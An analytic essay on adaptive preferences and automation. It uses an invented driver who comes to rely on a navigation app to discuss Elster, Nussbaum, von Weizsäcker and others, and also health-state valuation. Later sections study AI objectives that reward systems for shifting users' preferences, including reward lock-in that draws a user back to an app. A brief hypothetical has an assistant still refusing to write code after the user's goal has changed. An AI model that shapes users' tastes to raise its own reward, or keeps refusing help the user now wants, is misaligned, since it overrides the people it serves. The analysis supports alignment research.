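Elster's other test, which he offers tentatively, is whether a person's rankings reverse when her options change. She may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or make finer distinctions among the things she can now get. But if she strictly preferred x to y under the old options and strictly prefers y to x under the new ones, Elster suspects adaptation. For example, if the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries, losing the grapes gives him no reason to reverse that preference.

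### The driver's new taste

Unlike the fox, who never had the grapes, the driver gained an option when she got the app and later lost one she already had, when finding her own way stopped being easy. Her own choices led to that loss. Elster sees no problem when people deliberately restrict their options to suit what they already want, as some couples do by marrying, but the driver did not intend to lose her skill.

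Suppose her tastes have changed, so that her attachment to finding her own way has fallen from 5 points to −1. It matters when this happened. She had lost nothing on the day she installed the app, so any pleasure she took in it then was not sour grapes. If she stopped enjoying navigation only after she had become bad at it, she is much more like the fox. The office workers who found unaided writing dull a few minutes after using ChatGPT were not like the fox, because their skill had no time to fade.

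She seems to pass that test in a loose sense, because she can switch the app off whenever she likes. A stricter sense requires the option she has lost, which is finding her way at an effort of 4. She cannot do that today, but an offer of free retraining would restore the option. If she understands the offer, trusts it and still refuses, she passes in the stricter sense too. Even then, her taste may have formed during the years when navigating was hard and outlasted them.

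The driver fails the test of reversed rankings. When she could navigate well, she preferred finding her own way to using the app. Now she would prefer the app even if her skill were restored. A driver who had lost only her skill would pass, because she would still prefer finding her own way if she could do it easily. But someone who tries an unfamiliar food and likes it has also reversed a ranking, so failing the test shows adaptation only if learning can be ruled out.

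To check that, an observer could retrain her and take the app away for a month. If her attachment climbed back towards 5, her new taste would look like a habit. If it stayed at −1, she may have learned that she would rather think about other things while driving. The result would still be open to argument, because she might also learn from a month of skilled navigation, by rediscovering a pleasure she had forgotten.

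How she talks about the two options is another clue. Her attachment fell by 6 points, 4 because she valued navigation less and 2 because she enjoyed the spared attention. By Elster's contrast, valuing navigation less looks like sour grapes, while enjoying the spared attention looks more like appreciation of something new.

Elster concludes that nobody can tell from a person's preferences alone whether they are adaptive, so ethics must also consider their history. He doubts that a record of past preferences would be enough. Such a record might identify someone whose wants shift whenever her options do, but only crudely, because people don't adapt consistently. A value learner with ten years of the driver's trips would have such a record but would still need to know how she came to want what she wants.

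### Satisfaction as a measure of welfare

Sen used adaptation to argue against measuring welfare by how satisfied people are. A person who has long been poor may learn to take pleasure in small things and stop hoping for more, and she would then report little dissatisfaction in a survey. Measuring development by satisfaction therefore favours the status quo. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that adaptation raises the same difficulty for theories that equate wellbeing with happiness and those that equate it with getting what one wants.

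In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes talking with women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When asked what had changed most, they said they were cleaner. Nussbaum writes that their discontent had risen sharply, but few people would say that the programme had made them worse off.

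Nussbaum rejects two extreme responses. Subjective welfarism treats all existing preferences as equal, so it would have left the women without water as long as they did not ask for it. What she calls platonism ignores preferences and relies on an independent argument about what is good. She thinks this shows too little respect for experience, including the fact that the women were happy with the changes and would not choose to go back. Her approach starts from a list of central capabilities, which are things people should be able to do and be, and lets people decide whether to use them.

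A value learner could apply this distinction by helping the driver keep or regain her ability to navigate, through occasional practice or an offer of lessons, without pressing her to use it. But Nussbaum's argument is about the basic principles of a constitution, and she allows that preferences may be a good guide elsewhere. Navigating a city unaided is far less central than clean water. Her argument better supports teaching children enough arithmetic to notice when a calculator's answer is absurd.

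Elster shows that satisfaction can also mislead in the opposite direction. He asks whether the Industrial Revolution was good for people in Britain if it raised their wants faster than their incomes. They might say, "We were happier before we got these fancy new things", and add that they would now be miserable without them. A utilitarian who uses only preference rankings cannot recommend either society, because people's old tastes favour the old one and their new tastes favour the new one. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would have to recommend going back. Elster finds this unacceptable, because people gain autonomy when they begin to want more than they had been resigned to.

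Rankings don't settle the driver's case either. Adding up satisfaction favours the app, because she scores 10 using it with her new tastes and scored 9 navigating on her own with her old ones. Elster's objection applies here too. If she has merely resigned herself to being unable to navigate, some of those 10 points should perhaps count for less.

### Bruckner's and Khader's replies

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks Elster and others condemn too many adaptive preferences. People's preferences constantly respond to their options and past choices, and nobody objects when someone grows fond of the career she ended up in. He argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates these from the rest. If the driver considers her liking for the app and approves of it, its origin does not count against it. He admits that the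 appraisal needs some standard, since people can endorse irrational preferences, but he thinks requiring full information would be too demanding.

On this view, Elster's complaint that adaptation happens unnoticed is much weaker. The philosopher Ben Colburn had made a similar complaint, arguing that covert influences make preferences defective. Bruckner (2011) replied in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn had not shown anything wrong with preferences formed this way. The driver did not notice her taste changing, just as most people did not notice how they came to like their favourite music.

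Serene Khader, who writes about women in poor countries, judges adaptive preferences by their effects. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she rejects Elster's view that they are irrational and unconscious. She calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that do not favour flourishing, and the person might give it up after scrutinising it and living in better conditions. Khader argues that public institutions should respond by deliberating with the person about what would improve her life, rather than overriding her.

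By this definition the driver's preference for the app is almost certainly not adaptive, because people who follow directions around a city can flourish. Someone who crosses dangerous ice with only a GPS device is at much greater risk, but even her preference for relying on it may have formed in good conditions. The definition would cover more serious cases, such as a worker whose employer makes her rely on a tool until she no longer cares about the skills that could get her another job.

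Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and each has a counterpart in automation:

- They mistake making the best of a bad situation for a real preference. A driver may follow the app only because her dispatcher's deadlines leave no time for anything else.
- They overlook trade-offs that circumstances have imposed. A programmer may let her debugging skills fade because she needs the income that comes with faster work, while still caring about both.
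- They confuse difference with deprivation. An adult who never learned long division and doesn't miss it may simply live differently from her grandparents.

The reviewer finds these mistakes illuminating but disagrees with the definition. Khader defends it partly by arguing that calling people non-autonomous leads to disrespectful policies, and the reviewer objects that this doesn't show they are autonomous. The reviewer also asks why a reasonable choice made in bad conditions should count as an adaptive preference, since nothing is wrong with the preference. That objection matters because, if the deadlines are the problem, a value learner should not try to change the driver's mind.

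### Von Weizsäcker's condition

Economists have a practical reason to assume that tastes are fixed. If a policy changes people's preferences, then judging the policy by those preferences is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. Von Weizsäcker (2013), who makes this comparison in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that preferences can still be used to judge policies if they change in a regular way.

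The regularity he needs is a lean towards the status quo. Write y ≻ₓ x when someone who has got used to x prefers y. Preferences are adaptive, in his sense, if for any two options

y ≻ₓ x implies y ≻ᵧ x,

and if the same holds when "prefers" is weakened to "likes at least as much". Someone living in Berlin who would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris once she has settled there. This is a different idea from Elster's. It doesn't require anyone to have lost an option, and a person whose tastes never change satisfies it too.

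The condition allows people in two different situations each to prefer their own. If the driver is used to finding her own way, she scores it at 9 and the app at 8, so she would keep navigating herself. If she is used to the app, she scores it at 10 and finding her own way at 5, even after retraining, so she would keep the app. Each version of her would say that she is the better off of the two.

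The condition forbids always preferring the option one doesn't have, as when the driver wants the app while she is navigating and wants to navigate while she is using the app. Changes that such a person welcomes can leave her worse off. Elster describes an example that von Weizsäcker published in 1971, about a person obsessed with novelty. She starts with half a unit of one good and one and a half of another, and always accepts a trade that gives her more of whichever she has less of. She moves to 0.75 and 0.5, then to 0.25 and 0.75, then to 0.375 and 0.25. After the third trade she has half as much of each good as she had after the first, though she considered each trade an improvement.

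### Improvements that never circle back

Von Weizsäcker calls a series of changes an improvement sequence if the person prefers each new option to the last, judging by the tastes the last one gave her. His main result is that if preferences are adaptive, no improvement sequence returns to its starting point. A summary of his later article, *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), also states the converse, that if no improvement sequence returns to its starting point, preferences are adaptive.

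In the 2013 paper, he shows that adaptive preferences rule out circles by assuming that preferences change smoothly, that people prefer more of every good to less, and that the indifference curves of two different tastes cross at most once. With more than two goods, he also assumes that anyone who can reach an option by a detour can also reach it by a more direct route. For the converse, he assumes that a person's long-run choices at given prices and income don't depend on her initial tastes.

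The condition on pairs of options does not by itself prevent cycles, as he shows with three options. A person used to A ranks them B, A, C, from best to worst. Once used to B, she ranks them C, B, A, and once used to C, she ranks them A, C, B. Every pair satisfies the condition, but she will happily move from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. His extra assumptions rule out such cycles, though they suit divisible quantities of goods better than a choice among a few tools.

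Von Weizsäcker proves that if no improvement sequence circles back to its start and long-run choices don't depend on initial tastes, a single fixed scale, V, ranks all the options. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. A value learner could then use V as its baseline instead of choosing between pre-adoption and post-adoption preferences.

The driver doesn't meet the second requirement. Given the same options and retraining, she ends up navigating if she starts with her old tastes and following the app if she starts with her new ones. Von Weizsäcker expects people in such cases to settle on something better than the nearby alternatives, though it may not be the best overall.

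The idea of moving by small steps still applies to her. Suppose that she could also use the app only for traffic alerts, and that her tastes shift a little with each way of driving. These scores are invented, and they assume that she has kept her skill:

| What she is used to | Own way | Traffic alerts only | Full directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own way | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Traffic alerts only | 7 | 9 | 10 |
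| Full directions | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Suppose a driver who finds her own way would welcome traffic alerts but refuse full directions. Once she is used to the alerts, she welcomes full directions, and after that she never wants to go back. By von Weizsäcker's reasoning, full directions are the better option because a series of changes, each of which she welcomes at the time, leads to them, and no such series leads away from them.

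He supports this with what he calls the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people who know that their tastes will change still prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, as long as they expect not to end up back where they started. He considers this a weak assumption that everyday life bears out. It is plausible for someone whose income is rising, but less so for the driver, who might decline the traffic alerts if she knew what they would lead to. A value learner that relied on the axiom would have no reason to tell her about those effects.

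Von Weizsäcker's theory also predicts that changing tastes amplify the effect of prices. In his example, a 1% fall in the relative price of one good at first raises its consumption relative to the other by about 0.5%. As people get used to the new mixture, the effect grows to 1%. A cheap tool could therefore become more popular over time even if nobody lost any skill. But in this example people's tastes drift back once the old price returns, so a temporary discount would not lock anyone in, whereas it did in the models of skill loss.

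### Arguments for earlier preferences

The main argument for judging a tool by the preferences people had before adopting it is that the tool had no part in forming them. If the app changed what the driver enjoys, citing her enjoyment as evidence that the app is good for her is circular. The argument is strongest when the tool's suppliers gain from the change. Elster condemns the deliberate manipulation of wants as a violation of autonomy, even if the person ends up content.

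But the driver's circumstances shaped her earlier preferences too. Elster notes that people with few options are more likely to have adapted to them. Before the app existed, she could find her own way, read a map or ask a stranger, so she may have come to enjoy navigating because she had to do it. We would have more reason to trust her old preference if she had kept the app on her phone for months and left it off on familiar roads.

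Serving people's earlier preferences can also prevent changes they would later welcome. Von Weizsäcker recalls that Prussian kings had to persuade or force their subjects to eat potatoes, and that the subjects came to prefer them. A value learner that served the subjects' earlier tastes would have kept potatoes out of their diet. But their later approval doesn't excuse the force. If it did, a company could justify imposing any product that people eventually got used to.

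### Arguments for later preferences

Post-adoption preferences have the advantage of experience, because the driver has now tried getting around both with and without the app. Elster thinks the preferences of someone who knows both sides of a question should count for more than those of someone who knows only one, provided that she has learned something and not merely got used to the change. Nussbaum likewise gives weight to the fact that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not return to their old lives.

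However, the driver's experience of the two options is uneven. She has used the app recently, but her memories of navigating skilfully are years old, and she does it badly when she tries today. She became habituated to the app while learning about it, much as patients adjust to an illness while learning what it is like. She could even out her experience by alternating between the two, but Elster warns that people who kept switching between ways of life to gain information would have "less substance as persons". That loss is serious when the choice is between the city and the countryside, but small when it is between two ways of driving to work.

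### Weighing past, present and future selves

A value learner might count both sets of preferences. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit examined whether past desires matter. If the date of a desire makes no difference, a person's past desires should count as much as her future ones. Yet someone who longed to be a poet in his youth and no longer does seems to have little reason to write poems. This is partly because many desires are conditional on their own persistence. A person who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then.

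Many of the driver's earlier wishes were probably like this. She wanted to find her own way on Sunday drives only for as long as she enjoyed it, and would not have asked anyone to hold her to it afterwards. But she may also have wanted never to become someone who depends on a device. That wish was about the possibility that she would stop minding dependence, so it still applies now that she has stopped. The poet's case suggests that even such a wish may lose its authority if she has changed her mind for good reasons, so a value learner would have to find out whether she has.

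Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person should decide by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. He gives past selves some weight, partly because the present self benefits from sacrifices they made. Retraining leaves the driver 1 point better off by her old tastes and 5 points worse off by her new ones. If only these two selves count, the average favors retraining only when the old tastes have more than five-sixths of the total weight. Like an average with equal weights, a weighted average assumes that a point means the same to both selves.

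Future selves are harder to include, because the decision helps determine which of them will exist. The driver will later prefer finding her own way if she retrains and her old taste returns, but she will prefer the app if she stays on it, so in either case she would approve of the choice she had made.

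## Eight objectives for a system that can change its user's preferences

If the driver would approve of either choice once she had made it, an assistant can't use her later approval to decide which one to recommend. That approval is even less useful when the assistant's directions change her tastes, because a system that seeks her approval could then get it by changing what she approves of. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this situation and compared eight objectives that a designer might give the system.

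### A model in which the reward can change

Engineers often describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action that affects the world's next state, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of functions, one for each "cognitive state" a person might be in. A cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can change it. They call the resulting model a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP.

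The driver has two cognitive states, her old tastes and her new ones, and the system has two actions, giving directions and staying silent. As long as she keeps her skill, a month of finding her own way scores 9 by her old tastes and a month of directions scores 8. By her new tastes, the same months score 5 and 10. We can score any month by either set of tastes, including months in which she would hold the other set. For example, a driver who loves finding her way can dislike the prospect of a year in which she no longer cares about it.

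A designer could instead treat her tastes as part of the state of the world and keep a single reward function. The obvious choice is a function that scores each month by her tastes at the time, which is already one of the eight objectives.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The driver's situation is ambiguous because staying silent is best under her old tastes and giving directions is best under her new ones.

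Whether a system influences someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if her reward function develops differently than it would under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences her. Influence doesn't have to be intended, so directions meant only to save the driver time count as influence if they change her tastes.

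### Twelve months of directions

Suppose the system decides whether to give the driver directions on familiar roads for a year. She starts with her old tastes and keeps her skill. Her tastes change after the first month if she uses the app and otherwise stay the same.

In the table, R(θ, t) is the score of month t under tastes θ. Her tastes are θₜ in month t and θ₁₃ after the year ends. Sums run over all twelve months.

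| Objective | What the system maximises | No app | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t) | 108 | 118 |
| Final reward | Σ R(θ₁₃, t) | 108 | 120 |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₁, t) | 108 | 96 |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ R(θ, t), weighting each θ by its probability in month t under inaction | 108 | 96 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t), but only among policies that don't influence her | 108 | Ruled out |
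| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the current month alone | 9 | 8 |
| Privileged reward, old tastes | Σ R(θ\*, t), with θ\* = old | 108 | 96 |
| Privileged reward, new tastes | Σ R(θ\*, t), with θ\* = new | 60 | 120 |
| ParetoUD | No sum: Σ R(θ, t) must be at least as high as under inaction for every θ | Passes | Fails |

Under real-time reward, the first month with the app scores 8 by her old tastes and each of the other eleven scores 10 by her new ones, for a total of 118. Final reward uses the tastes she ends up with to score the whole year, so the total is 120.

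ParetoUD requires the system to choose a policy that is unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning that it does at least as well as inaction by every set of tastes the person could come to have. The policy must also be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other UD policy does better by one set of tastes and at least as well by all the rest. This extends Pettigrew's test for nudges, which a nudge passes if people agree both before and after it that it helps them. A year of directions is not UD because it scores 96 by the driver's old tastes and inaction scores 108. Even one month of directions would fall short by one point.

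Real-time and final reward therefore favour the app. Initial, natural-shifts, constrained and myopic reward, along with ParetoUD, favour leaving it off. The result under privileged reward depends on what the designer builds in.

The two objectives that favour the app are close to common practice. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time roughly maximise real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings resembles final reward, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them. It can also resemble myopic reward, because training usually counts only the next answer. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions about who gives the feedback and when.

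### Planning further ahead

Directions lower the driver's score by one point in the first month and raise it by one in every later month. A system maximising real-time reward would therefore be indifferent if it planned over two months, and would choose the app if it planned over three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two reward functions where the person cannot return to the first. If the person's long-run average score is higher after the change than the best she could average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about. Final reward favours the app even over a single month, because it scores that month by the tastes she has at the end of it, which the app has changed.

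Planning only one month ahead protects the driver on familiar roads but not elsewhere. Suppose she spends a month in a district she doesn't know, where the effort of finding her own way is 7. By her old tastes, her own way scores 6 there and the app scores 8, so a myopic system gives directions. Her tastes then change, so when she gets home it gives directions there too. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as their example of a cost that a myopic system misses, because it gets a click now but makes the user trust the site less later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

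### One scale for two sets of tastes

The total of 118 adds 8 points scored by the driver's old tastes to 110 scored by her new ones, which is valid only if a point is worth the same in both. If a point by her new tastes were worth less than about 0.91 of a point by her old ones, real-time reward would favour having no app. Final reward would do so below 0.9. Nobody has measured how much a point by her new tastes is worth relative to one by her old tastes.

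Initial reward, privileged reward, myopic reward and ParetoUD don't need a shared scale, because they compare policies by one set of tastes at a time. Natural-shifts reward and constrained reward need one only when the person's tastes would change even if the system did nothing.

A shared scale can also lead a system to influence a person even when her old and new preferences both favour inaction. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person's first reward function gives inaction 5 and influence 0, and her second gives them 25 and 20. A system maximising real-time reward would still influence her at every step but the last, because the second function scores both actions higher than the first does. An app that made the driver score everything higher could be chosen for the same reason, even if she always preferred to have it off.

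She couldn't protect her old tastes by scoring the app more harshly from the start. If she were allowed to exaggerate before the change, she could exaggerate in the other direction after it, and neither set of scores would stabilize.

### A driver who already relies on the app

If the year starts with the driver as she is today, with faded skill and new tastes, a system maximising initial reward uses her new tastes as its baseline. A year of directions then scores 120 and a year of finding her own way after retraining scores 60, so the system keeps the directions on. The same objective kept them off when the year started with her old tastes.

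Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Suppose two weeks abroad without a signal revive the driver's pleasure in finding her own way. The system still uses her recorded tastes, which score a month of finding her own way at 5 and a month of following directions at 10, so it has a reason to draw her back to the app. Updating the record periodically might not help, because a driver who still relies on the app when the system asks will say that she wants to keep it. In the models of skill loss, people kept using a tool because it had become hard to give up. Here the system's objective gives it a reason to keep her using the app even if she could easily stop.

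Several other objectives keep her on the app too. Even if a month of skilled navigation brought her old tastes back, real-time reward would be 5 + 99 = 104 for retraining and 120 for directions. Final reward would be 108 for retraining and 120 for directions, and myopic reward would be 5 for retraining and 10 for directions. Natural-shifts reward, constrained reward and ParetoUD all refer to inaction, and it is unclear what inaction means for someone who already uses the app.

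### The reluctant poet

Serving a person's earlier preferences can require changing her. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a man who wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting to.

In the adapted version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he finds he dislikes it.

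An assistant maximising initial reward pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, because a poet's life scores highly by the ambition he started with, but every step scores −10 by the tastes he now has. Myopic reward leads to the same result. So does natural-shifts reward, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. These three objectives kept the driver off the app, but they push Derek into a life he dislikes. Under final reward, the assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops, so that his ambition returns in time for the years of poetry to score highly. Real-time reward, constrained reward and ParetoUD leave him alone.

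Suppose a programmer tells her AI assistant never to write code for her, because she wants to become someone who works unaided. A year later she has the skill but hates the work. If the assistant still refuses to help, it is serving an ambition she no longer has.

The programmer's view of the change matters. Parfit thought people can usually ignore a desire they lost by changing their minds about what is worth wanting, but he made an exception for changes they regard as a corruption. The refusals may be what the programmer wants if she thinks she has become lazy, because she then still holds her old ideal in some form, but they are not what she wants if she thinks the ideal was a mistake.

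### Unwanted influence or too much caution

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Constrained reward and ParetoUD are the cautious ones, and in several of the examples they allow only inaction. Privileged reward avoids the problem only if someone can say which preferences to privilege, whether the driver's old ones or the ones she would endorse on reflection. Even then, it can shift a person's preferences away from the chosen ones, as it would if the designer privileged Derek's ambition.

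Two of their examples suggest that a ninth formula would not help. In one, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but seeing them would make him a believer who wants more. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the couch. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she is energised she is glad of them and wants them to continue when she is next tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might accept a nudge for Diana. Yet the two cases have the same mathematical structure, so an objective calculated from that structure must treat them alike. Elster similarly thought that nobody could identify adaptive preferences without knowing their history. A designer could add that history to the model, but would first have to decide which parts of it matter.

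Each example has only two or three reward functions. The examples show that every objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail with real users. They also assume that the system knows people's tastes and how its actions change them, which it could not learn from the driver's trips alone. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose preferences are changing.

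*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, because inaction always counts as unambiguously desirable. Inaction does always pass the first part of the test, but it fails the second part whenever some other policy is better by every set of tastes.

Kanwal and Tran would instead limit how much a system may influence its user. They measure the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have under the system's policy and those expected under a chosen baseline policy. They set a maximum for that distance at each step and a budget for its total. The driver's attachment to finding her own way falls from 5 to −1. If we measure her preferences by that attachment, the gap is 6 in each of the eleven months after the first, or 66 in total. A budget of 30 would only delay the app until month 7, while a maximum gap of 5 would rule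 it out. Kanwal and Tran describe this maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap, even if it opens slowly.

Their approach does not specify the baseline policy, which could be minimal intervention or, in education, what a human tutor would do. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when a person's existing preferences involve harm, as in addiction.

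### Directions only on unfamiliar roads

So far the driver could only choose between directions everywhere and no directions. Suppose instead that the app could give directions only on unfamiliar roads. These make up a quarter of her driving, and finding her own way on them takes an effort of 7. She starts the year with her old tastes and her skill intact.

| Policy for the year | By old tastes | By new tastes |
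|---|---|---|
| No directions | 99 | 51 |
| Directions on unfamiliar roads only | 105 | 75 |
| Directions everywhere | 96 | 120 |

Giving her limited directions is better than giving her none by both sets of tastes, so ParetoUD no longer recommends inaction. Initial, natural-shifts, constrained and myopic reward also favour limited directions if this much use doesn't change her tastes, in which case the cautious objectives can do her some good.

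This doesn't remove the dilemma entirely, because real-time and final reward still favour directions everywhere, by 118 to 105 and 120 to 105 respectively. ParetoUD also permits more than it seems to, such as giving directions everywhere for eight months of the year and only on unfamiliar roads for the other four. By her old tastes, that scores 99, the same as no directions, and by her new tastes it scores 105. It therefore passes the test, even though by her old tastes it removes the app's whole benefit.

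Limited use might also change her tastes more slowly. Suppose they change once she has had the equivalent of one full month of directions, which takes four months at this rate. If the system continues to give directions only on unfamiliar roads, her real-time total for the year is 35 + 50 = 85, less than the 99 she would have had without the app, because for the last eight months she wants directions that it withholds. A myopic system would start giving directions everywhere in month 5.

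In the YouGov poll, far more people relied on turn-by-turn directions in unfamiliar areas than in their own community. This suggests that limited use can last, although a single poll can't show whether the people who rely on directions close to home used to be more selective. A designer who used the compromise would need to check now and then whether the driver still enjoyed the roads where the app stayed silent.

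### What counts as inaction

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system can always do nothing, but they admit that inaction is hard to define in practice. In their clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content have compared those algorithms with a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all.

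Researchers trying to stop AI systems from causing side effects have faced the same problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the system began. A system penalised for departing from it has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway.
- Under the inaction baseline, the system has never acted. A system that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt then has a reason to put it back, because the vase would have broken without it.
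- Under the stepwise baseline, the system does nothing instead of its latest action, and everything it did before still stands.

The second baseline can be dangerous for someone who already depends on the system. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that a system using this baseline should reverse its earlier effects as far as possible, regardless of the harm this may do. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) adds that neither form of inaction is always safe. For example, if a navigation app stops giving directions in the middle of a complicated junction, the driver may be worse off than if it had never given any.

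These baselines lead to different advice for the driver who already relies on the app. The table gives her monthly scores under three versions of inaction. We assume that she won't regain her skill unless she retrains, and that her old tastes could still return. Giving her directions scores 8 by her old tastes and 10 by her new ones, and retraining scores 9 and 5.

| What inaction means | By old tastes | By new tastes | What ParetoUD permits |
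|---|---|---|---|
| Directions continue as they are | 8 | 10 | Directions |
| The app goes silent today | 6 | 2 | Directions or retraining |
| She never had the app | 9 | 5 | Retraining |

In the second row, directions and retraining are both better than silence according to both sets of tastes, and ParetoUD doesn't rank one above the other. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. According to every set of tastes, either career is better than staying stuck, so the system may encourage either one.

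ParetoUD also considers only tastes the person could still come to have. If nothing could bring back the driver's old tastes, directions would pass under all three versions. An app that had wiped out a taste would therefore pass more easily than one that had only suppressed it.

Other people's choices also affect how inaction scores. Suppose a driver has never used the app and has kept her skill and her old tastes. Everyone around her has adopted it, and her dispatcher's new deadlines take 2 points off her score for every month she navigates unaided. A year of finding her own way now scores 84 by her old tastes and 36 by the tastes the app would give her, while a year of following the app's directions still scores 96 and 120. Her situation is no longer ambiguous, and every objective except constrained reward favours the app. Constrained reward still rules it out because it would change her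 tastes.

If nobody had adopted the app, she would have scored 108. Once enough drivers use it that dispatchers plan around it, a provider could sign up the rest one at a time. Joining would make each new driver better off, judged by any set of tastes, yet judged by their old tastes, all the drivers would have been better off if the app had never spread. For a provider that supplies most of the city, inaction should arguably mean that none of its users has the app. Inaction means something different for a small competitor, whose app could stop working without changing the deadlines.

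*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises personalised assistants for targeting a user's current preferences without allowing for changes in the user or in society. It studies alignment across a whole population instead. The driver needs a similarly broad approach, because an assistant that advises only her can't restore the 2 points she loses because of the deadlines. Her dispatcher could restore them by setting deadlines that a driver can meet while navigating unaided.

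## Institutions that had to choose a baseline

Some institutions have had to choose a baseline, whereas Carroll and colleagues could leave the choice among their eight objectives open. Health agencies deciding which treatments to fund have to choose whose ratings to use, because people who have an illness often rate life with it more highly than people who don't. Amish churches decide which devices their members may use, sometimes before members have got used to them.

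### Scoring a treatment

Many agencies compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they bring. Brazier (2005) explains in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation* that an analyst calculates QALYs by multiplying the years a patient can expect to live by a score for her health. Full health scores 1, and death scores 0.

One way to find the score is the time trade-off, in which people say how much of a life with the condition they would give up to live the rest in full health. Menzel (2020), in *Bias adjustment and the nature of health-state utility*, gives the example of people with paraplegia who would give up 10% of their remaining lifetime to regain the use of their limbs, which makes their score 0.9.

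This question resembles the offer of retraining, except that the driver also says how many hours of lessons she would sit through. Accepting a free course shows only that she would like her skill back, while the number of hours shows how much she wants it. However, this measure can't distinguish a driver who would refuse even a free course from one who doesn't care either way, because neither would give up any hours.

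A higher score for a condition lowers the value of curing it and raises the value of saving the lives of people who have it. In this invented example, patients score a condition at 0.9 and the public scores it at 0.6. The table shows the QALYs gained over ten years.

| Treatment | By patients' score | By the public's score |
|---|---|---|
| Curing the condition | 1 | 4 |
| Saving the life of someone who keeps the condition | 9 | 6 |

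Patients who have adapted well therefore make a cure look less valuable. A value learner that relied on the preferences people have after adopting automation would likewise assign little value to restoring a lost skill.

### Why patients give higher scores

The gap between the values that patients and the public give to health states varies with the condition. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, a time trade-off study, patients scored one severe state at 0.73 and the public at 0.65. The two groups hardly differed on the mild form of the same state (0.87 and 0.88).

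Brazier summarises three kinds of explanation proposed by Peter Ubel and colleagues. Healthy people may dwell on what an illness takes away and overlook the parts of life it doesn't affect. Patients may use the rating scale differently after being ill. Patients also adapt, often more than healthy people expect. But Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) found that people with new disabilities overestimated how much their well-being would improve.

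*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a test of the second explanation. People with and without diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia, before they rated the illness. If patients had simply become more generous raters, they would also have given the other circumstances higher scores, but they did not. In another study, dialysis patients and healthy people recorded their moods at random moments over a week, and the two groups' moods differed only slightly.

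But patients in good spirits may still badly want to be healthy. Loewenstein and Ubel asked people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, to imagine they had ten years to live. The median patient was willing to give up 18 months to live the rest without the colostomy, which implies a score of 0.85. In earlier research, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys. Loewenstein and Ubel suggest that people care about things their moods do not reflect, such as the range of activities open to them. They conclude that neither happiness nor choice is by itself an adequate measure of welfare.

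Patients and the public, then, mostly agree that health is better but disagree about how much better. Like the driver whose skill has faded but whose tastes have not changed, these patients would take back what they lost. Health agencies have less experience with the harder case, in which a person's new tastes reverse her old ranking. Brazier's example of deaf people who value their own state as highly as hearing people value theirs is closer to that case.

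### Which group the agencies ask

*Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reports that NICE, which assesses treatments for England and Wales, recommended using the general public's values. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency instead preferred the values of people who had the condition.

Helgesson and colleagues reviewed the arguments in 82 articles. Supporters of using the public's values say that the public pays for health care, that anyone might need it, and that patients have an interest in getting their own treatments funded. Supporters of using patients' values mainly say that patients know what the condition is like.

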